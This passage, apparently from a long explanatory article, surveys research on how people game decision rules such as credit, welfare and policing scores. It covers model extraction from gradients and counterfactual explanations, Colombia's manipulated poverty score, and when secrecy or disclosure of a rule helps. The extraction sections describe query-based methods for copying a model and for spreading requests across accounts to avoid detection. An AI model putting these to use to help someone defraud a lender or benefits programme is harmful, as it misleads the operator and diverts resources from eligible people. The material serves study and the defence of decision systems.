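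Somebody who knows the weight and the average can also work backward from an applicant's letter to her *a*, even if the letter doesn't state it. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes several that recover private data from stolen or shared explanations in this way. It recommends that operators store and restrict access to explanations as they would other sensitive data.

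### Copying a model from its explanations

An outsider who wants to know the rule behind a complicated model usually settles for an approximate copy. He submits many cases, records the answers, and trains his own model to reproduce them. People can then test false figures on the copy as often as they like, without the operator noticing, and submit only the version that works. Research on this kind of copying measures how many cases it takes.

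Milli, Schmidt and colleagues studied gradient-based explanations in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018). A gradient lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases. The two-feature lender's gradient is (3, 4) for every applicant, so a single gradient reveals both weights.

They also proved that an outsider can use gradients to reconstruct some simple neural networks exactly. For example, if the lender adds a bonus of 2 points for each unit of *a* above 50, the gradient is (3, 4) when *a* is below 50 and (5, 4) when it is above. An outsider who gets different gradients at *a* = 0 and *a* = 100 can test the midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Seven of these tests locate the change to within one unit, and the difference between the gradients, (2, 0), is the bonus per unit. A network of this type is a sum of many terms like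 this bonus, and the number of gradients needed depends on the number of terms, not the number of features.

In experiments on images of handwritten digits, Milli and colleagues copied a neural network well enough to classify 95% of new images correctly after requesting 10 gradients. They needed 1,000 predictions to do the same without gradients. With larger networks, gradients cut the number of requests only about tenfold. The comparison also favors gradients because each one contains 784 numbers, one for each pixel, while a prediction contains only a few.

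Banks are more likely to give people counterfactual explanations than gradients. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tested counterfactual explanations on neural networks trained on three public datasets. One was the Adult dataset, which covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows how often a copy of the network made the same prediction as the original for people the copy hadn't seen.

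| What the copier had | Cases submitted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, and real people's records to submit | 1,000 | 94–95% |
| Explanations, and how common each value of each feature is | 1,000 | about 93% |
| Explanations only | 1,000 | 84–86% |
| Predictions only, and real people's records to submit | 8,059 | 81% |

The copier didn't need to know how the original network was built. The copy also agreed with the original more often when the system gave several varied explanations per case, which designers recommend so that people can choose a change that suits them.

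The comparison with predictions alone is weaker than it looks, because the copy trained that way may have learned little more than to predict $50,000 or less for everyone. It was right about people's incomes 76% of the time. Always predicting $50,000 or less would be right about as often, since about three-quarters of the people in the Adult data earned that amount. A better method for learning from predictions might narrow the gap.

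Wang and colleagues found that one reason copies trained on explanations can be inaccurate is that they tend to put the cutoff halfway between a refused case and an approved one. If the simple lender refuses an *x* of 20 and answers that 61 would have been approved, the copy's cutoff will be at about 40. If the copier also asks what would have turned the 61 into a refusal and the lender answers 59, the copy's cutoff will be at 60. In tests on five datasets, including two about credit, copies trained on pairs like 61 and 59 matched the original best when the copier could submit only a few cases. With more cases, the other methods did about as well.

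A copy can agree with the real system in most cases and still not be useful for gaming it. Suppose a copy of the simple lender puts the cutoff at 53 instead of 60. It makes the right decision for 93% of applicants, because it is wrong only about those between 53 and 60. But an applicant at 50 who relied on it would fake three points and still be refused. A copy with a cutoff of 67 also has 93% agreement, but it would get him approved, after he had faked seven points more than he needed. The studies mostly report agreement over all cases, while gaming the system requires a copy that is accurate near the boundary.

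Oksuz and colleagues argue in their review that an explanation that tells people more does not necessarily leak more. The risk depends, they say, on whether the explanation contains the particular information an attack needs, and on what the attacker already knows. In one study they reviewed, explanations based on gradients that software had averaged or otherwise processed helped to copy models of simple images but were less effective on harder ones. Milli and colleagues, by contrast, found that a common method of smoothing made almost no difference. In another study, explanations that rated the importance of single pixels were too uninformative to help copy an image classifier, although the same methods worked well on tables of data.

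Oksuz and colleagues also warn against attributing an attack's success entirely to explanations. Many studies changed the copying method at the same time as they added explanations, so measuring what the explanations contributed requires testing the same method with and without them. Refusing to explain doesn't always prevent copying, because an attacker who can submit enough cases can estimate a model's local behaviour from its predictions.

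For a bank or a welfare office, the risk of copying depends in practice on how many answers one person can collect. An applicant who receives a single letter can't copy a neural network, but an online eligibility checker that accepts made-up figures could give anyone 1,000 answers in an afternoon. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that so few requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary use, especially if the person copying the model spreads them over several accounts.

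### What the complete model adds

An attacker with the complete model can work out the effect of every feature at once, which matters most when there are many features. Suppose a score is the sum of 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.1. To raise the score by 1.0 through one feature, he has to change that feature by 10, which an operator might notice. If he instead changes every feature by 0.01, the score rises by

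1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0

No single change is large enough to look strange. If the operator converts the score into a probability with the standard logistic function, raising the score by 1.0 takes a case from 50% to 73%.

The attacker has to know which way to move each feature. Suppose half the weights are 0.1 and half are −0.1, and he doesn't know which are which. If he guesses the directions at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03, as likely down as up. If he knows the weights, he gets every direction right, and the same small changes raise the score by the full 1.0, about 30 times as much.

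Spam, images and long documents can be altered in many ways because they contain thousands of words or pixels. A loan application usually has far fewer features that the applicant can change. She still doesn't have to guess if she can see the complete model, but if the rule is linear, she could learn as much from one or two well-chosen explanations.

### A flag that officers can wait out

Rayid Ghani, who has built predictive models for police departments and schools, wrote in a 2016 blog post that many police departments use simple rules to identify officers who may be heading for serious misconduct. His example is a rule that flags any officer with more than three uses of force in 90 days and requires them to meet a supervisor. Some departments complained to him that officers understood such rules well enough to game them. An officer with two recent uses of force could be careful for a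 few days until the earlier incidents fell outside the window, and then carry on as before.

With a rule this simple, an officer can calculate exactly how often he can use force without being flagged. If he uses force once every 30 days, he never has more than three incidents in the window, so he can do so 12 times a year without a flag, but a colleague with four incidents in one month and none in the rest of the year gets flagged.

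An officer who holds back really is using less force that week, so this differs from gaming by faking a figure. Ghani considers the reduction a benefit in the short term. But the department wanted to find officers who need help, and those who time their restraint by the calendar don't get it. School districts raised a similar concern with him about a model that identifies students at risk of not graduating. They didn't want teachers to see the model, in case teachers raised maths grades to make their students look less at risk.

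Ghani was reporting what officials told him, and he does not say how many officers waited for the window to pass or how many teachers changed grades. He thought it better to look for features that people can game only by doing the right thing, and he did not recommend secrecy.

### Colombia's poverty score

The best field evidence of what happens when people learn a formula comes from Colombia. In the 1990s, the government began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100 on their housing, utilities, education and household make-up. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the software that calculated the scores, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

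Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined records collected between 1994 and 2003 on about 18 million people in urban areas. Until 1998, there was no reliable sign of a jump in the number of scores at the cutoff of 47. From then on, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over time.

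In most places, officials seem to have lowered scores by changing the answers, since the scores generally match the answers on file. This is easier when the formula shows what each answer is worth. Camacho and Conover looked for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers, and found about 415,000 people with suspicious records. Of these, 97% had scores below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but were all recorded with the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31. A search for a spike at the cutoff of 47 would have missed them, because 31 is well below it.

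Camacho and Conover also tested innocent explanations:

- The formula might produce more scores just below 47 by chance. They calculated the scores for all the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump there.
- A recession in 1999 might have made more families poor. But they applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, and the scores ran smoothly through 47.
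- Municipalities might have interviewed poorer neighbourhoods later on. The mix of neighbourhoods stayed about the same, and a gradual shift towards poorer families wouldn't create a sudden drop at one number.

Politics seems to have played a part. The jump at the cutoff was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before an election, which fits the idea that politicians lowered scores to win votes. Before officials had the formula, many municipalities conducted extra interviews ahead of elections, when many people believed that an interview was enough to get benefits. In the published version of the study, Camacho and Conover (2011) call the extra interviews strategic and the lowering of scores corrupt.

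They estimate that roughly three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. The cost was about 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that the harm depends on who benefited. If the families with altered scores were poor and the formula had misjudged them, changing their answers corrected a mistake.

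The timing is strong evidence that the formula mattered, but it is hard to say how much, because every municipality got it at about the same time and there is no group without it for comparison. Families were also learning in those years that an interview was not enough and that they needed a score of 47 or less. This gave politicians more reason to lower scores, whether or not they had the formula. The experiment in Kenya avoids this problem.

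It also mattered that the government gave the formula to the officials who recorded the answers. They could change thousands of records at once, while a family that learned the formula could only lie about its own home. When the government began a second census in 2003, it changed the questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. But families could still hear the questions, and Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study that found individuals manipulating the second census too.

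## When keeping the rule secret works and when it backfires

After people gamed Colombia's first poverty score, the government kept the next formula secret. Many companies have never disclosed theirs. Fair Isaac Corporation, an American credit-scoring company, keeps its exact formula secret to make gaming harder, and Google keeps modifying its secret search ranking for the same reason (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*).

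### The case for secrecy

If the simple lender keeps its cutoff of 60 secret and nobody tries to guess it, the lender makes no errors and no applicant spends anything on faking. A disclosed cutoff of 70 can be just as accurate, but it makes qualified applicants between 60 and 70 pay to alter their data. Under the secret cutoff, they would get their loans by telling the truth.

Secrecy also lets an operator use features that take almost no effort to fake. Suppose the lender notices that applicants who spend five minutes reading the terms repay more often. The lender can use this pattern as long as applicants don't know about it. Once the lender discloses it, applicants will leave the page open for five minutes whether or not they read it, and changing the cutoff won't make the feature useful again.

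Even an applicant who knows something about the rule may decide not to fake, as in the earlier example of someone who knew only that the cutoff lay between 55 and 75.

But these advantages last only while the rule stays secret. If all applicants learn that the cutoff is 60, those between 50 and 60 fake a 60, and 10% of the lender's decisions are wrong. If only half of applicants learn it, 5% are wrong. People sometimes organise to uncover a rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, by Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, mentions OpenSCHUFA, a project that collected data from the German public to reverse-engineer the country's secret SCHUFA credit score.

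### Hiding a rule that expects people to respond

A cautious lender might raise its cutoff from 60 to 70 in case people game it, and also keep the new cutoff secret. Suppose applicants still believe the cutoff is 60. Those between 50 and 60 pay to fake a score of 60 and are refused anyway. Those between 60 and 70 think they already qualify, so they change nothing, and the lender wrongly refuses them. They make up 10% of all applicants. If the lender had disclosed the new cutoff, it would have made no errors.

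The table shows the lender's errors for several beliefs, if everyone trusts their belief and can add up to ten points.

| What applicants believe the cutoff is | Errors if it is really 60 | Errors if it is really 70 |
|---|---|---|
| No idea, so nobody fakes | 0% | 10% wrongly refused |
| 60 | 10% wrongly approved | 10% wrongly refused |
| 69 | 1% wrongly approved | 10% wrongly refused |
| 70 | 0% | 0% |
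| 71 | 0% | 1% wrongly refused |

A cutoff of 60 is accurate if people don't respond to it, so a lender that is confident of keeping its rule secret has little reason to raise the cutoff. If the lender does raise it to 70, it has good reason to say so, because the higher cutoff is accurate only if qualified people know they have to add points.

Ghalme and colleagues call the extra error from hiding a rule of the second kind the price of opacity. If *f* is the operator's rule and *g* is what people believe the rule to be, then

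price of opacity = P[*f*(Δ*g*(*x*)) ≠ *h*(*x*)] − P[*f*(Δ*f*(*x*)) ≠ *h*(*x*)]

Here *h*(*x*) is the true outcome, Δ*g*(*x*) is what a person with true features *x* reports in response to *g*, and Δ*f*(*x*) is what the same person reports in response to *f*. The first term is the error rate when people respond to their guess, and the second is the rate when they respond to the actual rule. If the secret cutoff is 70 and people believe it is 60, the first error rate is ten percentage points higher than the second.

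### Why a small misunderstanding can be expensive

In the table, a lender with a cutoff of 70 does as badly if applicants believe the cutoff is 69 as if they believe it is 60. Cutoffs of 69 and 70 give different results only for the 1% of applicants between them, but everyone between 59 and 69 who wants a loan reports exactly 69 and falls one point short. People who fake do no more than they think necessary, so they gather at the believed cutoff, where even a small mistake affects all of them. Guessing too high does much less damage. If applicants believe the cutoff is 71, the only qualified people who lose out are those between 60 and 61, who think they can't reach it.

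Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people who get a different decision because they have to guess the rule. They prove that everyone in this set is rejected under secrecy but would have been accepted if the rule were disclosed. Their main theorem is that the price of opacity is positive whenever the set's share of the population is more than twice the disclosed rule's error rate.

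Suppose a disclosed rule makes errors on 4% of applicants, and keeping it secret changes the decision for 10%. Secrecy can correct the decision for at most 4% of applicants, so it must replace a right decision with a wrong one for at least 6%. It therefore raises the error rate by at least two percentage points.

Secrecy can also reduce errors. Suppose the lender sets its cutoff at 62, which isn't high enough to stop much gaming. If it discloses the cutoff, everyone from 52 upwards gets a loan, and the lender wrongly approves 8% of applicants. If it keeps the cutoff secret and applicants believe it is 61, everyone who games their score falls short, and the lender's only error is to refuse the 2% of applicants between 60 and 62. Secrecy improves accuracy by six percentage points. Ghalme and colleagues give an example, with data drawn from two overlapping bell curves, in which secrecy still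 clearly reduces errors even as people's guesses improve.

### The price of opacity in simulations

Ghalme and colleagues first used a simulated population with one feature, which followed a bell curve centered on 0. People above 0 were qualified, and anyone could raise their value by up to 2. Each person saw the features and decisions of a few others and used them to estimate the rule. With very few examples, keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points. The increase shrank to about 30 points with around 100 examples and then leveled off, although people's estimates had become nearly perfect well before that.

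The loss from secrecy probably stayed so large because guessing too low does much more harm than guessing too high. About 48% of this population lies between 0 and 2. Nearly all of them lose out if they guess slightly too low, but hardly any do if they guess slightly too high. In a related test with one feature, the loss was about 35 points roughly half the time and zero the other half.

The second experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending website. The lender applied the strategy-robust rule of Hardt and colleagues to six features, such as available credit and length of credit history. When simulated applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary model on honest data, which got 84% of cases right. When they had to guess the rule from a few examples, accuracy fell by about nine points. Even when each applicant had seen 4,096 examples,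 accuracy was about four points lower than when they knew the rule.

Creditworthy applicants bore much of this loss. When they had few examples to learn from, roughly half of them missed out on a loan they would have received under the disclosed rule. Prosper once had a social network, so the researchers could also simulate people learning from their friends and friends of friends. One applicant's real features were good enough for a loan, but the simulated lender refused all but one of her contacts. She misjudged the rule as a result, changed her features and lost the loan. Secrecy therefore favours people who know many successful borrowers.

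The experiment used real features and a real network but simulated the applicants' responses. Its correct answers were Prosper's own credit grades rather than records of who repaid. The result also depends on applicants fully trusting their guesses about the cutoff. If those who believed it was 69 all aimed for 70 to be safe, the simple lender's errors would disappear. Ghalme and colleagues tried some cautious strategies but left more subtle ones to later work.

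The price of opacity also compares hiding a rule with disclosing that same rule. An operator that chooses secrecy could use a different rule, such as the cutoff of 60, so a positive price of opacity doesn't prove that the best disclosed rule beats the best secret one.

### Hidden rules that change

Many operators assess people one after another and adjust their rule as they learn. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an operator that hides its current rule from people who know the earlier ones. For example, university applicants may know last year's admission cutoff but not this year's.

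People in this model respond to a weighted average of past rules. The latest rule has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 0, people consider only the latest rule. If it is close to 1, they weight all past rules almost equally.

Suppose a lender has long accepted only payslips as proof of income, and secretly starts accepting only tax returns instead. Every applicant is qualified but can send just one document, and chooses the one with the better record of acceptance. After *n* decisions under the new rule, payslips have a share of γⁿ in the average of past decisions, and applicants switch to tax returns when this share drops below a half. With γ = 0.9, the lender wrongly refuses seven applicants in a row before they switch. With γ = 0.99, it refuses 69. It would have refused none if it had announced the rule change.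 The delay is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

Hiding the rule also makes it harder for the lender to learn from its mistakes. If the rule is public, an applicant who can't qualify even by changing her file has no reason to change it, so a refused file shows her true features. If she has to guess the rule, she may change her file and still be refused. When different kinds of applicants can produce the same file, the lender can't tell which kind it turned down.

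Shao and colleagues show that an operator with a hidden rule can keep its mistakes to about *k*/(1 − γ) times the best guarantee for a disclosed rule, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here *k* is the largest number of kinds of people who can produce the same file. With *k* = 5 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 50. They also prove that the factors *k* and 1/(1 − γ) are each unavoidable in some cases, unless the operator has only a few candidate rules to choose from.

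These worst-case results assume that an opponent picks the order in which people arrive and settles every tie against the operator, and that the operator doesn't randomise. They also assume that some rule would make no mistakes if people knew it and responded to it. A real lender that hides its rule shouldn't expect 50 times as many errors. But the delay in the payslip example can happen without an opponent if applicants rely on the past.

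The operator achieves the guarantee by rarely changing the hidden rule. It keeps each rule until that rule has made a set number of mistakes (12 when γ = 0.9), so that people's beliefs can catch up. Google instead changes its ranking rules often, to keep people who game them guessing. Frequent changes hurt an operator more when deserving people also need to know what to do.

### Disclosure as a reason to improve

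A person can respond to a disclosed rule by improving, which the operator may want. Wang and colleagues summarise a 2019 model of this by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. A student can raise an exam score by studying or by cheating, and the teacher sees the score but not how the student got it.

Suppose an hour of study adds 3 points to a student's exam score and 3 to her score on a spoken test, while an hour spent preparing to cheat adds 5 to the exam and nothing to the spoken test. She gains more points by preparing to cheat if only the exam counts (5 rather than 3), but more by studying if both count equally (6 rather than 5). However, the spoken test can't change her behaviour unless she knows it counts.

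Wang and colleagues found that disclosure can help an employer even when it destroys one of the employer's best features. In their model, an employer can't tell talented applicants from untalented ones before hiring, and it uses two features to assess them. One is education, which is causal because it makes anyone more productive, and which is easier for talented people to acquire. The other is only correlated with talent, and anyone can acquire it; their example is wearing glasses. If the employer keeps its rule secret, applicants know that education counts but can't guess the other feature. If it discloses the rule, they all acquire that feature, which makes it useless to the employer.

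Suppose an employer has 50 talented and 50 untalented applicants and pays each person it hires $50,000. A talented worker produces $80,000 and an untalented one nothing, and education adds $20,000 to either. Forty of the talented applicants and 10 of the untalented ones wear glasses. If the rule is secret and nobody gets an education, the employer hires the 50 people with glasses and makes $700,000, which is 40 × $80,000 minus 50 × $50,000.

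After disclosure, everybody wears glasses, and applicants can stand out only through education. The employer's profit depends on who finds it worth the cost.

| Who gets an education after disclosure | Whom the employer hires | Profit under secrecy | Profit under disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the talented | The 50 talented | $700,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Everyone | All 100 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
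| Nobody | Nobody | $700,000 | $0 |

Disclosure helps the employer most when education costs less than the wage for talented people and more than the wage for the others. Before disclosure, talented people didn't need education because their glasses usually got them hired. If everyone gets an education, the employer gains only if education raises output by more than $17,000 per worker in this example. If education costs both types more than the wage, disclosure removes the employer's only useful information, so the employer does better to keep the rule secret.

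Disclosing the rule can hurt applicants even when it helps the employer. Suppose education costs talented applicants $30,000 and untalented ones $60,000. Under secrecy, a talented applicant has an 80% chance of the job, worth $40,000 on average. Under disclosure, she is certain to get the job but keeps only $20,000 after paying for her education. An untalented applicant loses a 20% chance of the job, worth $10,000 on average. The employer gains $1.8 million, while applicants lose $1.5 million in total. Wang and colleagues also found conditions under which both sides prefer disclosure, but say that in most cases where the employer prefers it, applicants don't.

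They find that the more reliable the secret feature is, the more often disclosing it is worthwhile. When glasses are a very reliable sign of talent, talented people can rely on them and neglect education, so revealing the feature changes their behaviour more. But when everyone ends up educated, education must add more to output for disclosure to be worthwhile.

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports that the findings hold under several extensions of the model. But the model assumes that nobody can fake an education. If applicants can buy a convincing false diploma for $1,000, everyone will have one after disclosure, and neither feature will help the employer distinguish between applicants.

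### Randomised rules

An operator can also choose its rule by lottery and reveal either the rule drawn or only the odds. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies an operator that has to learn a good rule while people keep arriving. It cites earlier work by Ahmadi and colleagues, which found that the operator does better by revealing the rule drawn. If people respond only to the odds, the operator's extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, may grow in proportion to the number of people. The operator can make them grow more slowly than that if people respond to the rule drawn.

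One of Hutton and colleagues' methods shows how an operator can benefit from revealing its random choices. At randomly chosen moments, the operator approves everyone and tells applicants it is doing so. They then have no reason to change their features, so the operator sees the true ones and can discard candidate rules that would have misjudged those applicants. With 100 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, the operator approves about 2% of applicants this way. If it hid these moments, people would fake their features then too, and it would learn less. A bank might still find it too expensive to lend to one applicant in fifty without any check.

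Hutton and colleagues prove that when no candidate rule is perfect, the extra mistakes need grow only with √(*T* log *n*), where *T* is the number of people and *n* is the number of candidate rules. With the same 10,000 applicants and 100 rules, this is about 215, compared with about 1,900 for an earlier guarantee, ignoring constant factors in both. The rate is as good as when nobody games the system. But the method requires the operator to know which changes people can make.

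Revealing the draw doesn't help every lender. Suppose the simple lender tosses a coin to choose between cutoffs of 60 and 70. If it announces the result before people apply, it makes 10% errors half the time and none the other half, or 5% on average. If applicants know only the odds, those between 55 and 60 find it worth faking a score of 60 for an even chance of a loan, while those between 60 and 65 accept the same chance without faking. The lender then wrongly approves 2.5% and wrongly refuses 2.5%, so its errors still total 5%, but applicants spend half as much on faking as they do when the result is announced. A fixed, disclosed cutoff of 70 would be more accurate than the coin toss, whether or not the lender announces the result.

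### A simulation with ride-hailing drivers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires companies such as ride-hailing platforms to explain the main parameters of their automated decisions to workers. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulates the effect of this disclosure on a platform that pays idle drivers to move to areas where it needs them. The simulation uses Manhattan taxi records from one day in 2016 and 500 simulated drivers. A language model called Jev makes each driver's decisions, instructed to maximise that driver's income.

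The platform used one of two policies. Under the reactive policy, it sent drivers to areas that had just lost passengers for lack of a car. Under the anticipatory policy, it forecast demand and paid a driver to move only if it expected the move to bring in more than it cost. Only some of the simulated drivers received a plain-language description of the policy.

| Effect of disclosure | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
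|---|---|---|
| Share of paid moves that drivers accepted | From 22% to 75% | From 19% to 73% |
| Platform's daily profit | Down 3.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Average driver's daily income | Down $2.80 | Up $4.70 |

Before disclosure, drivers turned down most of the reactive policy's offers, and many then drove without pay to places where the platform wanted them. Once they understood the policy, they accepted the offers, and the platform paid out about $3,400 more a day and earned about $2,000 less in commission. No driver falsified anything, but the policy, like the lender's secret cutoff of 60, worked well only while people didn't understand it. The anticipatory policy did no worse when drivers understood it.

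This evidence comes only from simulated drivers, and Wang and Fielbaum say they had no validated model of how human drivers act on disclosed rules. In a smaller test with ten drivers, disclosure reduced the reactive policy's profit when Jev made the decisions and raised it when another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made them. They used only Jev for the Manhattan simulation, so even the direction of the 3.7% change may depend on the model. Each simulated driver also had access to only about the last half hour of its own history, while real drivers exchange information for months and may already have worked out much of what the platform would disclose. If so, disclosure would change their behaviour less than it did in the simulation.

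### Beliefs, leaks and real improvement

Whether hiding a cutoff of 70 hurts the lender depends on what applicants believe the cutoff is, which the lender can partly learn from its own data. If they believe it is 60, their reports cluster at 60. A lender that predicted this could set a secret cutoff of 61, which would refuse all the fakers and wrongly refuse only 1% of applicants. Ghalme and colleagues prove that an operator who can predict people's guesses can learn a good secret rule from data. But the advantage may not last, because refused applicants will tell others that 60 is no longer enough.

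Whether a secret cutoff stays more accurate than a disclosed one depends on how fast it leaks. Suppose the cutoff is 60, and 80% of applicants would fake if they knew it, while the rest never would. The best disclosed cutoff is then 70, which wrongly refuses the honest fifth of those between 60 and 70, or 2% of all applicants. A secret cutoff of 60 causes no errors at first. If another 2% of applicants learn it and become willing to fake each month, errors rise by 0.2 percentage points a month and reach 2% after ten months, after which the disclosed cutoff is more accurate. A lender that could find a new secret feature every ten months would keep its errors below 2%, but it would have to know how fast its secrets leak. The studies include anecdotes about leaks but don't measure how fast they spread. In Colombia, the spike at the cutoff appeared within about a year and a half after the government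 explained the formula to officials, and it kept growing for years.

If applicants can improve, a lender that keeps its cutoff secret misses out on good loans, even if the secret never leaks. Suppose the lender discloses its cutoff of 60 and everyone between 50 and 60 reaches it by really saving. The lender then makes 50 good loans per hundred applicants instead of 40. But some applicants may fake their savings instead. If a good loan earns $100 and a bad one loses $400, disclosing the cutoff is more profitable than a perfectly kept secret only if more than 80% of those who respond improve. Checking the figures against bank records would raise the share who improve, because editing a statement would no longer get anyone from 55 to 60.

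## Decision rules that hold up when people know them

An operator that discloses its rule can still limit gaming by choosing weights that account for how people respond to the rule, relying on features that are hard to fake, or checking what people tell it. A field experiment in Kenya tested the first approach and measured how much accuracy a rule loses when people can see it.

### Fitting the rule to the response

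Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, show how to fit a strategy-robust rule, which an operator trains on how people will behave once the rule is in force. The decision in their model is an amount, such as the size of a loan, instead of a yes or no:

payment = α + β*x*

Here α is a constant and β is the weight on the feature *x*. Everyone wants a larger payment, and moving *x* by a distance *d* costs a person ½*cd*². Each extra unit brings in β and costs more than the unit before it, so people stop when the next unit would cost exactly β. This happens at *d* = β/*c*, and a person whose natural level is *x* ends up at

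*x* + β/*c*

With several features, *x* and β become lists and *c* becomes a matrix *C*, which can also represent cases where faking one feature makes another easier to fake. Behaviour then moves from *x* to *x* + *C*⁻¹β. Björkegren and colleagues fit the rule to *x* + *C*⁻¹β, whereas an ordinary method fits it to *x*. Since the shift depends on β, each candidate rule produces different data, and the computer looks for the rule with the lowest error on the data that rule would produce. The lender in an earlier example did the same with one feature when it settled on a weight of 0.59.

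Suppose β is 2 and everyone has the same cost of gaming, with 1/*c* equal to 1. Everyone raises *x* by 2, which raises every payment by 4, and the operator lowers α by 4. Payments are then what they would have been without gaming, but each person has incurred a cost of 2. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulate this case in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* and find that accuracy stays the same however low the cost of gaming falls.

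Now suppose that 1/*c* is 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest, who can't fake at all, and that the operator can't tell the two groups apart. Payments rise by 4 for the first group and 0 for the second. If the operator subtracts the average rise of 2 from α, half the people are overpaid by 2 and the other half are underpaid by 2. With β at 1, payments rise by 1 or 0, so subtracting the average leaves each payment wrong by only a half.

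A lower weight also makes the payment reflect less of the real differences between people. The table shows the trade-off if the right payment is 2*x* and *x* has a variance of 1.

| Weight β | Squared error from ignoring real differences | Squared error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The best weight is about 1.2, assuming that gaming ability is unrelated to what people deserve. If deserving people find a feature easier to change, their gaming helps identify them, and the operator may want to keep a high weight on that feature. In an appendix simulation of this case, gaming reduced an ordinary rule's squared error from 24.6 to 20.5, and a strategy-robust rule brought it down to 10.4. When deserving people found gaming harder, the ordinary rule's error rose to 80.1 and the robust rule's was 29.5.

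### Why general shrinkage doesn't solve it

Many standard methods already shrink weights. LASSO, one of the most common, adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. This makes a rule shorter and less dependent on quirks of the sample. But the penalty does not depend on how hard each feature is to fake.

Suppose the right payment is 1.4*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Half the people can fake *a* on the same terms as before, and nobody can fake *b*. A LASSO penalty that reduces each weight by 1 leaves 0.4 on *a* and drops *b*, so the operator keeps only the feature that people can fake. The best strategy-robust weights are about 0.96 on *a* and the full 1 on *b*. They give a squared error of 0.41, compared with 2.0 for LASSO.

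A milder penalty that takes 0.32 off each weight would lower LASSO's error to 0.54, so some shrinkage helps. But the operator couldn't find that penalty by testing rules on clean data. Nobody is gaming the rules in that data, so with plenty of past cases the best penalty looks close to zero.

An operator that tests decision rules only on data from before people respond to them can pick the wrong rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three features, using numbers chosen to make gaming very damaging. Before people responded, an ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 and the strategy-robust rule had 7.3. Once people responded, the ordinary rule's error was about 4,200 and the robust rule's was 6.9.

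Retraining the ordinary rule on only the latest data didn't help, because it kept alternating between two bad rules. Retraining on all the data collected so far worked better in the appendix's results. The error fell to 10.1 in the third round and eventually settled at 7.2, almost as low as the robust rule's. An operator that gets quick feedback and can tolerate two rounds of very high error may therefore not need to measure anyone's manipulation costs, but this approach won't work for a lender that waits years to see defaults.

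Like the weight of 0.59, strategy-robust weights are hard to maintain, because higher weights usually fit the resulting data better. In *Improving Information*, slides on their theory, Frankel and Kartik list Google's search, Amazon's product rankings and government targeting as cases where a single operator could commit to lower weights. They contrast these with credit scores, where lenders compete and the market settles on whatever best fits the current data. They suggest that making those decisions more accurate might take government policy or collusion.

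### Paying people for how they use their phones

In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults owed money on digital loans, which are based on phone use. Some borrowers had learned to game the lenders. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, which recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app on their phones. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the team from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them, such as their income.

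For the first 19 weeks, the team measured how participants normally used their phones and how easily they changed their behaviour. Participants received a flat payment in some weeks, and in others the app offered a reward for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The amount was also random, and was sometimes a deduction. By comparing the weeks, the team could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

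The estimates imply that a reward of one cent per call would lead a typical participant to make about two more calls a week, but to receive only about one more. The same reward for texts would lead to almost 30 more texts. Some of these estimates are imprecise. In a simple comparison, a cent per text led to 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16. People also differed in gaming ability, as the model requires. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

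The team then used the estimates to build rules for eight traits, including income, intelligence and marital status. For each trait, it used LASSO to fit a standard rule and also fitted a strategy-robust rule. It limited both to three behaviours so that they would fit on a small screen. The table shows the two rules for income.

| Behaviour | Extra actions per week for a reward of 1 cent each | Weight in the standard rule (cents) | Weight in the robust rule (cents) |
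|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Texts received | 27 | +0.07 | none |
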